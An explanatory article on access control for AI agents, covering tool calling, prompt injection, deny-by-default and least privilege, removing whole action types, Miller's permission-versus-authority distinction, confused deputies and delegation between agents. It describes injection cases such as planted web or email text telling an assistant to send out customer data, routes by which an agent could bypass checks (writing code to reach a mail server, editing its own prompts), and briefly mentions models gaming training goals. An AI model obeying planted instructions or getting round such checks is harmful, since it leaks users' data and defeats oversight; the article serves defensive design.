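# Access control for AI agents: removing whole categories of actions

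## Agents, tools and permissions

Access control for AI agents limits what an agent can do by restricting the tools, credentials and network routes available to it. An agent here is a system in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through tools such as database queries, web requests, email or code execution. The practice borrows from an older branch of computer security that developed around machines shared by many people. It works because language models only produce text, so other software must carry out an agent's actions in the outside world and can block them.

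*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the emails, retrieves content and writes to local storage, although nobody wrote a program with those steps in that order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which the model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running.

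### How a model's output becomes an action

Developers call this arrangement tool use or function calling. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes it as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model determines when to call them but does not run anything itself.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a supplier about a late delivery. The application (the ordinary software around the model) sends the model this request and a list of tool descriptions. Each description includes the tool's name, what it does, when to use it, and a schema for its inputs, such as a recipient and a body for an email tool. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for the GPT models, these descriptions enter the model's input as text and count towards its length limit and cost.

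The model then produces either an answer for the user or a proposed call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its inputs in a format that a program can parse. No email exists until the application extracts the name and the inputs and runs the matching code. The application then adds the result, such as a confirmation or an error message, to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which proposes another call or finishes. One response can contain several calls, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the task takes.

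A code sample in the OpenAI guide shows that the action a model calls for can differ from what the code does. The function that matches calls to code recognizes two names, `get_weather` and `send_email`, and raises an error for any other. The sample's `send_email` only prints the message on the developer's screen and returns the status "sent", so a model could not tell from that result alone that no email was sent.

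Anthropic offers versions of web search, web fetching and code execution that run on its own servers. The developer enables the tool in the request, and the tool usually runs before the application receives anything. Afterwards, the developer can read what ran and what came back. An organization that wants to inspect each call before it executes therefore has fewer ways to do so than it has for tools in its own code.

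Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for listing and calling tools. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created for the protocol in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading information.

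### Action types, execution paths and prompt injection

An action type is the kind of step the model proposes, such as "send external email". The input contains the details, such as the recipient and the text, so two emails to different people have the same action type but different inputs. An execution path is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Kaptein and colleagues record each step as an action type, an input and an output. Their action types are coarse (a model call, a tool call, a delegation to another agent). Permissions need finer types, one for each thing an organization might want to allow or deny separately.

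The same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues report seeing paths of a handful of steps and paths of thousands. Earlier steps also affect later ones, because their output becomes part of the model's input when it chooses what to do next. For example, a figure from a database can end up in an email twenty steps later.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that steers the agent towards actions its user did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker never communicates with the application and instead plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrated attacks on test applications and on real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing. Among other effects, the planted text could control whether and how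 an application called other software. For example, if an assistant looks up competitors' prices, an attacker might add a line to a price page telling the assistant to email the customer list to a certain address.

Training and filtering make such attacks less likely to work, but it is doubtful that they can prevent them all. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone enters database commands in a form field, and programmers can prevent it by passing the user's text to the database strictly as data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same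 way.

Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing an entry in a project's issue tracker, discovers that the entry depends on another one, and summarizes both. This is helpful, but attackers exploit the same mechanism. The helpful case differs from an attack in where the new text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about the text's origin.

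Instructing a model never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge, but does not block it if the model proposes it anyway. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that if a check relies on a model's judgement and is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1% of cases. A permission, by contrast, is a grant held outside the model that lets an agent perform a type of action on a resource. No wording in the model's input can change that grant unless the surrounding system lets the agent change its own grants.

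### The access matrix, roles and least privilege

The standard way to think about permissions dates from the era of time-sharing computers. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) modeled permissions as a table. Each row belongs to a domain, which is a context with certain powers, such as a user's session or a running program. Each column belongs to a protected object, such as a file. The cell where they meet holds a set of access attributes, such as "read" and "write". In a table *A*, domain *d* may perform operation *a* on object *x* exactly when *A*[*d*, *x*] contains *a*.

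In Lampson's example, domain 1 can read and write a certain file, while domains 2 and 3 can only read it. When a domain tries to read the file, the program in charge of files looks up the cell for that domain and file and refuses if "read" is missing. The decision doesn't depend on the content of the request or the reasons behind it.

Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. They can store each row with its domain, as a list of what that domain may use, or each column with its object, as an access control list of which domains may use it. An agent's set of permitted tools is much like a row.

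An empty cell means refusal, a design choice now usually called deny-by-default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms and credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the default is no access, and the system identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of what to allow tends to shut out a legitimate user, who soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of what to forbid tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For an agent, deny-by-default means that a newly installed tool stays unavailable until someone grants access to it.

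Another of the eight is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main benefit is a limit on the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. (A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access.)

Filling in a large matrix person by person is laborious, so organizations usually group permissions by job. In role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to a role and then assigns people to that role. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline, though they do not use the term. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that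 a police request for it reaches the right manager.

All of this requires the system to identify which row to consult. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that party may do. Lampson illustrates authentication with a process named 6389 that sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9 to another process. The receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system adds the sender's name, which the sender cannot change. This identifies the sender with certainty but doesn't establish whether 6389 may have what it requests. Surapani and colleagues apply the distinction to agents, whose requests can carry a valid access token and still go beyond what the user delegated.

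### Why agents strain permissions designed for people

Lampson observed that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply equally to programs, so access control for software is not new. But agents differ from ordinary programs, which have a settled purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an Android app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose permissions in advance and show them to the user at installation. An analyst can also read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, because the model in effect composes a new program for each request.

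Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. Least privilege here would mean access to that issue, the ability to write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no writing. The system could wipe the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is secure but throws away what the agent has learned. Otherwise it must revise the permissions while untrusted text from the issue page is in the model's input. They treat this as an open research problem.

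It is easier to give the agent everything that any of its tasks might need. A review of 89 primary sources by Surapani and colleagues lists excessive tool privileges as a recurring risk and cites a finding that Model Context Protocol servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine. Tool lists can also be long. OpenAI suggests that developers aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn for accuracy, but even a list that short could combine confidential databases with several ways of sending messages out.

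Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to query a database and permission to send email has everything it needs to leak the data. An employee may hold similar permissions, but her employer relies on her knowing the policy and having something to lose, and would be surprised if a sentence on a web page could redirect her. The employer can't safely make the same assumptions about an agent.

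Identity becomes harder to pin down too. In a conventional application, the person who clicks the button is usually the person whose rights the system checks. Surapani and colleagues note that with an agent up to four parties may be involved: the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. If a junior employee asks the assistant for salary figures and the assistant queries the payroll database under its own account, the database authenticates the assistant correctly and learns nothing about the employee. (Security researchers know the general pattern as the confused deputy.)

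### A report-writing assistant

One scenario in Kaptein and colleagues' paper involves an agent that prepares a report. It reads customer records and financial data, fetches competitors' prices from the web, and emails the result outside the company. As a test case, suppose a slightly larger version of this agent has six action types.

| Action type | Resource | Example of an input |
|---|---|---|
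| Read customer records | Customer database | All accounts in the northern region |
| Read financial data | Finance database | Revenue by product, last quarter |
| Fetch web pages | Public web | A competitor's price list |
| Calculate | Calculator | Percentage change between two totals |
| Send internal messages | Company messaging system | A summary for the sales team |
| Send external email | Mail server | A report for a client |

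The organization's one rule about combining these is that once the assistant has read financial data during a task, it must not send external email in that task.

Suppose also that the assistant receives 100 tasks, all invented for this example. Working out last quarter's margins and posting them to the sales team requires financial data but no external email. Writing to a client about a changed delivery date requires only external email. Sending an investor the latest revenue figures requires financial data first, then external email. Comparing competitors' prices for a colleague requires neither.

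| What the task involves | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Reads financial data, sends no external email | 34 |
| Sends external email, reads no financial data | 24 |
| Reads financial data, then sends external email | 6 |
| Neither | 36 |
| Total | 100 |

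## What it means to remove a category of actions

A category is one action type, or several that an organization permits or withholds together. The organization removes a category by taking its action types out of the agent's allowed set, which lists the action types the agent may use. An enforcement point, where software checks each proposed action and can stop it, then blocks every proposed action of those types. If the company with the report-writing assistant removes "send external email", the assistant keeps its other five action types but cannot email anyone outside the company on any task.

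### The fixed-permission formula

Kaptein and colleagues treat a rule about an agent's behavior as a function that returns the probability that a proposed action would break the rule. The function can use four inputs: the agent *A*, the path *P* it has taken so far, the proposed action *s* (its type and its input), and a record Σ that the organization keeps across all its agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. Fixed permissions are a special case:

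π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = 0 if the type of *s* is in Allowed(*A*), and 1 otherwise.

The path, the shared record and the input inside *s* do not affect the result. With external email removed, a proposal to send revenue figures to a stranger scores 1. So does a proposal to tell a client that a delivery will arrive on Thursday, even if the assistant has read nothing confidential. A proposal to post all the revenue figures in the company's messaging system scores 0, because that type of action is allowed.

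An organization usually has several rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules' scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If a fixed permission gives a score of 1, its factor in the product is 0 and the combined score is 1, so a low score from another rule cannot offset a removal.

Removing a category of actions requires enforced compliance, meaning that no proposed action can execute without passing a check. Scoring an action doesn't stop it by itself, and compliance is voluntary if the agent asks for a decision and could skip asking.

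Removing an action type prevents any path that contains it from being completed. Suppose the removed type is external email. Before the agent can send its first external email, the enforcement point looks up the type, finds a score of 1 and refuses the action. The refusal doesn't depend on the earlier steps, so it applies to paths of any length, including those nobody anticipated.

An administrator can also decide which types of action to allow before a task begins. Kaptein and colleagues point out that rules about the agent alone, such as a requirement that it have a documented owner, need checking only once. A fixed permission also depends on the type of action proposed, so software must still look up each proposal, but with six types the administrator can write down all six answers in advance. The company's rule about financial data doesn't allow this, because whether the assistant may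 send external email depends on whether it has already read the data.

### How many sequences a removal cuts

If each of ten steps can be any of the assistant's six action types, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sequences. Removing external email leaves 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, or about 16%. The other 50,700,551 sequences each contain at least one external email.

This 16% doesn't measure the remaining risk. It changes with the number of steps, from 58% for three-step sequences to 2.6% for twenty-step sequences, and it is the same whichever type the company removes. If the company removed only the calculator, the assistant would also have 9,765,625 sequences left, and it could still email the company's accounts to anyone.

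The count treats all sequences as equally likely, but an agent picks steps that suit its task. A sequence of ten calculations gets the same weight as one in which an email follows a database query, with eight sensible steps around them. In the example, only 30 of the 100 tasks involve external email.

Some sequences are also more harmful than others. The company forbids external email after the assistant has read financial data. In 5¹⁰ of the sequences that obey this rule, the assistant never reads financial data. In the rest, it first does so at some step *k*. Each earlier step can be any of the five types other than reading financial data, and each later step can be any of the five types other than external email, which gives 5⁹ sequences for each of the ten values of *k*. In total, 5¹⁰ + 10 × 5⁹ = 29,296,875 sequences obey the rule and 31,169,301 break it. Removing external email eliminates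 every sequence that breaks the rule, along with 19,531,250 that obey it, but an attacker needs only one harmful sequence among those that remain.

### Instructions, training, filters, input limits and approval

Suppose an attacker plants text on a competitor's price page that tells the assistant to email last quarter's revenue to an outside address. Removal is one of several controls that could prevent this email.

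| Control | What stops the email | What must fail for the email to go out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing text to the model) | The model follows the instruction and does not propose the email | The model overlooks the instruction or follows the planted text instead |
| Training to refuse | A learned tendency not to propose such emails | The tendency does not hold for this wording or context |
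| Content filter | Software that classifies the web page, the email or the proposed action | The classifier misjudges it |
| Limit on inputs | Code that compares the recipient with an approved list | The list contains the attacker's address |
| Human approval | A person who reads the proposal and rejects it | The person approves it |
| Removal | An enforcement point that refuses the type | The allowed set is wrong, or the email takes a route that avoids the check |

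Instructions and training make the model less likely to propose the email. Similarly, telling an agent to prefer its less powerful tools makes it less likely to use the more powerful ones. Kaptein and colleagues don't count prompts as a case of their function, because a prompt changes which paths are likely without evaluating any of them. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context.

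Training can still give strong protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. With no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with full access, succeeded 19.03% of the time. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were designed to target an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted a newer model directly might do better. A company that replaced one model with another could change its exposure by a factor of about 200 without changing any permissions, whereas removing a category of actions would apply equally to both models.

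Surapani and colleagues add that training leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to examine. Training also optimizes a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and models sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. They recommend using training to reduce how many bad actions a model proposes and having a check outside the model make the final decision.

Content filters depend on recognizing harmful text. The NCSC is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Filters can also miss harm that comes from an earlier step. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a filter can detect a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent read confidential deal data before sending the email.

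Some newer filters check the proposed action as well. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic found that it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on a set of adversarial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Like removal, this check is separate from the model's own choice of action, but it depends on classifying content, and attackers can try to write content that it misclassifies.

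People did much worse on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study and replaced one of each tester's routine permission requests with a dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was presenting the results as a reason to use its classifier. But its usage data are consistent with the results, since users approve 97% of permission requests. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they may review more carefully when requests are less frequent and easier to assess. Kaptein and colleagues accordingly treat approval as a step that a system can require, and they focus mainly on deciding when to ask and what to show the reviewer.

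Limits on inputs come closest to removing a category of actions. Ordinary code makes the decision, for example by comparing an address with a list, so planted text can't change the result however persuasive it is. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called Progent that checks each call against written rules about tool names and inputs. External email is still allowed under a limit on addresses, so the assistant can write to approved clients, but it can also send them the wrong figures.

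### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

Removing a category of actions addresses the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls this vulnerability excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

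A tool has excessive functionality if it includes operations the job doesn't need, as when a document reader can also delete documents. It has excessive permissions if the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. For example, a tool for reading a database might connect through an account that can also change records. A system has excessive autonomy if it carries out high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

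OWASP's example is an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email, using a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tells the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could use a plugin that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with a read-only credential, or require the user to review every draft and press send.

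The read-only plugin and the read-only credential both remove the agent's ability to send email, but in different places. The plugin gives the agent no function for sending. With the credential, the mail service rejects attempts to send even if the agent has such a function. A developer who uses both is still protected if one fails. Having the user review drafts leaves sending available and relies on the user's attention. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage without preventing the action. It also advises developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the requests instead of asking the model whether an action is allowed.

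The 2026 edition of the list keeps the same three causes of excessive agency and moves it from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says it tested practitioners' views against thousands of real incidents for the new edition, though the ranking still reflects professional judgement as well as recorded harm. Prompt injection stays in first place, although incident counts alone would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop it. To deal with prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that the model will eventually follow planted instructions and limiting in advance what it may do.

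### How finely to draw a category

The system's builder decides what counts as one step, and Kaptein and colleagues note that coarser steps make rules less precise. The fixed-permission formula depends only on the action type, so a category is suitable for removal if the enforcement point can determine from the type alone whether a proposed action belongs to it.

"Email" meets this test if the assistant has a single mail tool. Removing that tool is simple, but it also blocks email to colleagues. The report-writing assistant could still reach them through the company's separate messaging system.

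If one tool sends all email, an external message to an investor has the same type as an internal message to a colleague, and only the address distinguishes them. A check on the address is a limit on inputs. The company could make external email a separate type by building two tools, one that delivers only to addresses in the company directory and one that delivers anywhere, and then removing the second. This moves the address check into the internal tool's code. If the directory includes a mailing list with outside members, the internal tool can still send email outside the company.

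Credentials can also limit which categories of actions can be removed. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary credential scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify a recipient. A mail service that checks only the scope can block all email, but it can't block only external email.

A developer can remove "external email with attachment" by building a mail tool that has no field for attachments. This blocks attachments well enough, but the category doesn't match the harm well, since the assistant can put the revenue figures it would have attached in the body of the message.

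Whether an email goes to a new recipient depends on the company's earlier correspondence as well as the address, so "email to a new recipient" isn't an action type. An investor stops being new once someone at the company writes to her, so the rule can treat the same proposed email differently at different times. If the assistant's own earlier emails count, the rule is about its execution path. The company could make the rule an ordinary limit on inputs by fixing a list of known recipients at the start of each task.

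In principle, a developer can convert any limit on inputs into action types by defining "email to client 1", "email to client 2" and so on. This is practical for a few dozen clients but not for the text of emails, because nobody can list every possible text. The line between removing a type and limiting an input therefore depends partly on how the developer has divided up the tools. For security, it matters more whether ordinary code can tell that a proposed action belongs to the category by comparing it with something fixed, or whether a person or a model has to interpret the content. Claude Code's auto mode has a "hard deny" category for sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anthropic designed the classifier to allow no exceptions to this rule in that mode, but the classifier must still recognize that a command belongs to the category, and it can make mistakes.

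Some action types are so broad that they contain most of the others. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a permission request. For 5%, the rule covered any command, and for another 43%, it covered a programming language such as Python with any input, which is nearly the same in practice. Removing "send external email" achieves little if the agent can run any program it writes. For this reason, OWASP recommends narrow tools, such as a file-writing tool for an application that needs to write a file, instead of access to a general command line.

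Types of action can also be too low-level to show what an action does. Some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, so a click that sends an email has the same type as a click that opens a menu. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that rules at this level are brittle, while rules written at too high a level may be too vague for a program to check. They describe ceLLMate, a system that confines browser agents by applying rules to the messages between the browser and a website, where sending an email and opening a menu look different.

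Even when the categories are well chosen, removing some tools does not restrict the ones that remain. Surapani and colleagues emphasize this gap and would also apply least privilege to the inputs of each call, the data that a tool returns to the model, and the authority that one agent passes to another.

### The argument for removal

The main argument for removal has four premises:

1. A model's output has no effect on the outside world until other software acts on it.
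2. Every route by which the agent could bring about the action passes through a check.
3. The check refuses the removed type, whatever the path or the input.
4. Nothing the agent can do changes the check or the allowed set.

If all four premises are true, the action does not execute. None of them depends on the model's intentions, competence or resistance to manipulation. This is useful because these properties are hard to measure, and evidence about them may not carry over to the next version of the model. A model that has misunderstood its task gets the same refusal as one following an attacker's instructions or pursuing some goal of its own.

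Removing a category of actions also makes the worst case easier to describe. The NCSC advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection could do anything an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. Removing a tool reduces that worst case, and a designer can say by how much without estimating how often attacks succeed.

Statistical protection that lets only 0.09% of attacks succeed is probably good enough for many actions, particularly if a failure would be easy to repair and removal would block a lot of legitimate work. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.09% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also learn from their failures. Removal is therefore most attractive for actions where a single success would do serious or irreversible harm.

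Removing a category of actions replaces trust in the model with trust in the people and software that control it. An administrator can allow the wrong type of action, and the code that checks actions can have bugs. These are familiar errors that someone can look for before the agent starts work. A correction applies to every action the agent later proposes, however an attacker words the text planted to manipulate the agent.

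A check must also run where the agent can't bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that many developers build checks into the agent's own program, where an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them.

The requirement to cover every route is harder to meet. Kaptein and colleagues say they assume the system is built to meet it and have not proved that it is. For example, an agent that can run code might write a short program that contacts the mail server directly and sends an email without calling the mail tool.

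## Removing a tool and removing an effect

If the company takes the mail tool away from its report-writing assistant, information can still leave the company if something else the assistant uses can send it out. It is therefore harder to show that an effect has been removed than to show that a tool has been removed. Computer security research had terms for this difference before language models existed.

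### Permission and authority

In his 2006 doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition*, Miller distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix system file `/etc/passwd`. Alice may write to the file and Bob may not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and her code writes whatever text he sends into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission to do so. An access matrix would correctly show an empty cell for Bob and the file, but anyone who read only that cell would wrongly conclude that Bob has no way to change the file. His authority depends on his permission to contact Alice, her permission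 to write, and her code's behavior. No access matrix records that behavior.

The distinction affects what least privilege means. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle requires the fewest permissions or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. An agent with three tools has few permissions, but it may have a great deal of authority if one of those tools can start any program in the company.

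Miller's definitions are informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, proposes formal ones for a small programming language.

### What the assistant can still do without email

Without external email, the assistant keeps five action types. The calculator and the two database tools don't need to contact anything outside the company. The web tool sends a request to an outside server every time the assistant uses it to fetch a page, so removing the email tool doesn't remove all external communication. The messaging tool may also reach outside the company, depending on where the messaging system can deliver.

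Miller describes a way to answer such questions without predicting what a program will do. To apply it to the assistant, an engineer draws an arrow from each component to every component it may contact, counting the outside world as a component, and then follows the arrows from the assistant. If no chain of arrows reaches the outside, the assistant can't communicate externally. If one does, the assistant might still be unable to, because some component in the chain may never pass anything on.

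A more careful analysis takes the code of some components into account and rules out chains that this code would block. The results are related as follows:

actual authority ⊆ bound from arrows and code ⊆ bound from arrows alone

Actual authority is impractical to calculate because it depends on everything the programs will do. But each upper bound includes all actual authority, so if an effect is missing from either bound, the programs can't cause it. An effect missing from the list of permissions may still be possible, because permissions are only a part of authority.

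Suppose the company's messaging system can notify customers as well as employees. The arrows alone then give the answer "maybe" to whether the assistant can reach customers. If engineers read the code and confirm that anything the assistant posts can reach only employees, the answer becomes "no", and the guarantee now depends on that code. For the web tool, the company could have a scheduled job save copies of a fixed set of price pages. If the assistant can read the copies but can't contact the job, no arrow leads from the assistant through the web tool to the outside. The analysis shouldn't rely on the language model's behavior to rule out a chain, since removal is meant to avoid that dependence.

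Permissions can also change. To answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", an administrator has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, for an agent, the administrator has to check whether it can edit the settings that list its tools, or ask another program to edit them.

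### Code execution

A tool that runs code is a single type of action, but it can do anything its environment allows. The code can use every file, credential and network connection available where it runs, so removing the mail tool stops an agent from sending email only if that environment offers no other way to send it.

Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to run code may also change itself by writing new functions, altering its own prompts or creating tools that persist after the task. They regard this as an emerging concern because most agents in businesses cannot run code without constraints, although programming agents are an obvious exception. Under one of their proposed rules, the organization records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the agent's definition when it registers the agent. Software recalculates the hash at the start of each task and blocks the task if it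 has changed. This catches changes made since registration, but it would miss a change the agent makes partway through a task.

An organization can still claim to have removed a category of actions from an agent that runs code, as long as the claim rests on the environment where the code runs. If the assistant needs code only for arithmetic, the company can run that code on a machine with no credentials or network connection. The analysis of arrows then gives the same "no", whatever the program contains.

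Another approach is to inspect the agent's code before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program to complete the user's task. Other software can then analyze how data would move through the program and compare the program with the user's goal. This approach depends on the program using tools with clear meanings, such as "send email", rather than clicks and keystrokes.

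### A tool with more rights than its caller

Some tools have rights that the agent itself lacks. The standard example comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story that Hardy calls nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so staff gave it a license to write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing information. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a license to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

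The user apparently had no right to write to the billing file, and there was no reason for the compiler to overwrite it. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license from Tymshare. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which of the two it was using for a particular file. He adds that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the license.

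The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users might have had a legitimate reason to do that. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and a list of them would have needed constant updating. Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, and then found that some programs needed more than two authorities.

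Hardy's preferred solution was to combine a file's name and the right to use it in a single object called a capability. The compiler would use one capability from Tymshare to write the statistics and another from the user to write the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

Miller and Shapiro show the same contrast with two Unix commands. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access to make the copy. Current systems still run `cat` with all of the user's rights.

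The assistant's messaging tool could be a confused deputy. Suppose the messaging system runs under an account that can email customers, because it also sends them outage notices. If the system accepts a customer as the recipient of a message from the assistant, the mail server will confirm that the messaging system's account may send email and then deliver the message. The assistant's allowed set and the mail server's check are both correct, but the company has not removed the assistant's ability to email customers.

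Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which a system treats text from an untrusted source as if it had the user's authority. They argue that the system should determine whose authority a call uses and whether that person or organization delegated it for that purpose.

### Delegation and combined permissions

Many agents can hand part of a task to another agent. The second agent has its own allowed set, so removing an action type from the first has no effect on the second. If *A* can't send external email directly but *B* can, and *B* does whatever *A* asks, then *A*'s authority still includes external email.

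One remedy is to let *B* use only the action types that both agents have whenever it works for *A*:

Allowed(*B* working for *A*) = Allowed(*A*) ∩ Allowed(*B*)

This matches Surapani and colleagues' expectation that, in well-designed systems, authority can shrink but not grow as one party delegates to the next. But they warn that in practice a subordinate agent may have its own credentials, memory and hidden instructions. Kaptein and colleagues represent delegation as one step that contains the second agent's whole execution path, and they leave open how rules for that inner path should carry over to the outer one.

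The remedy also applies only when a system can tell that *B* is working for *A*. Agents can influence each other without explicit delegation, for example when one writes to a shared folder that another reads. Organizations may also divide work between agents to satisfy a rule, so somebody has to examine the permissions of the whole group.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as the agent's own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of others. For example, if an assistant can write to a folder that a newsletter agent reads, and the newsletter agent can send external email, the assistant's effective autonomy can include sending external email.

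Parisel doesn't count every connection. The method assigns a distance to each pair of actions according to where their resources sit in the organization:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth in the organizational tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's worked example, the distance is about 0.055 between two sensitive resources in different parts of Finance and about 0.219 between a sensitive Finance resource and a sensitive Engineering resource. A connection counts as influence only if the largest relevant distance between the two agents' actions reaches a threshold that the organization chooses, which is 0.219 in the example. A separate limit of 0.5 applies to the distance between any two actions in one agent's effective autonomy.

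In one case from the example, an agent handles wire transfers and can write to a queue of signing approvals. A second agent reads the queue and can read a software release file in Engineering. Both agents stay within the limit of 0.5, even after the method adds the second agent's actions to those of the first. But the method flags the pair because an approval in the queue can open access to the release file, so one agent controls an approval and also influences the agent that benefits from it. The method also flags a pair in which an agent seeking access writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss both problems.

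The analysis is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that influence over an agent could lead to any of that agent's actions. In this it resembles Miller's bound, which uses only the arrows, except that Parisel's threshold removes some of them. In Parisel's example, the threshold removes a real connection with a value of about 0.014. A result with no flagged combinations therefore doesn't reliably rule out danger unless the organization sets the threshold to zero. The method also ignores the order of events, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. The worked example is invented, and Parisel has not measured how often the flagged combinations are dangerous in real organizations.

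### Complete mediation

Any claim that an action has been removed depends on complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a commentary on their 1975 paper, calls it the core of access control today. Saltzer's earlier version of the principle requires a check of "current authority". The word "current" matters for agents that work for hours, because a system that checks permission only when a task begins would keep allowing an action after an administrator had withdrawn permission.

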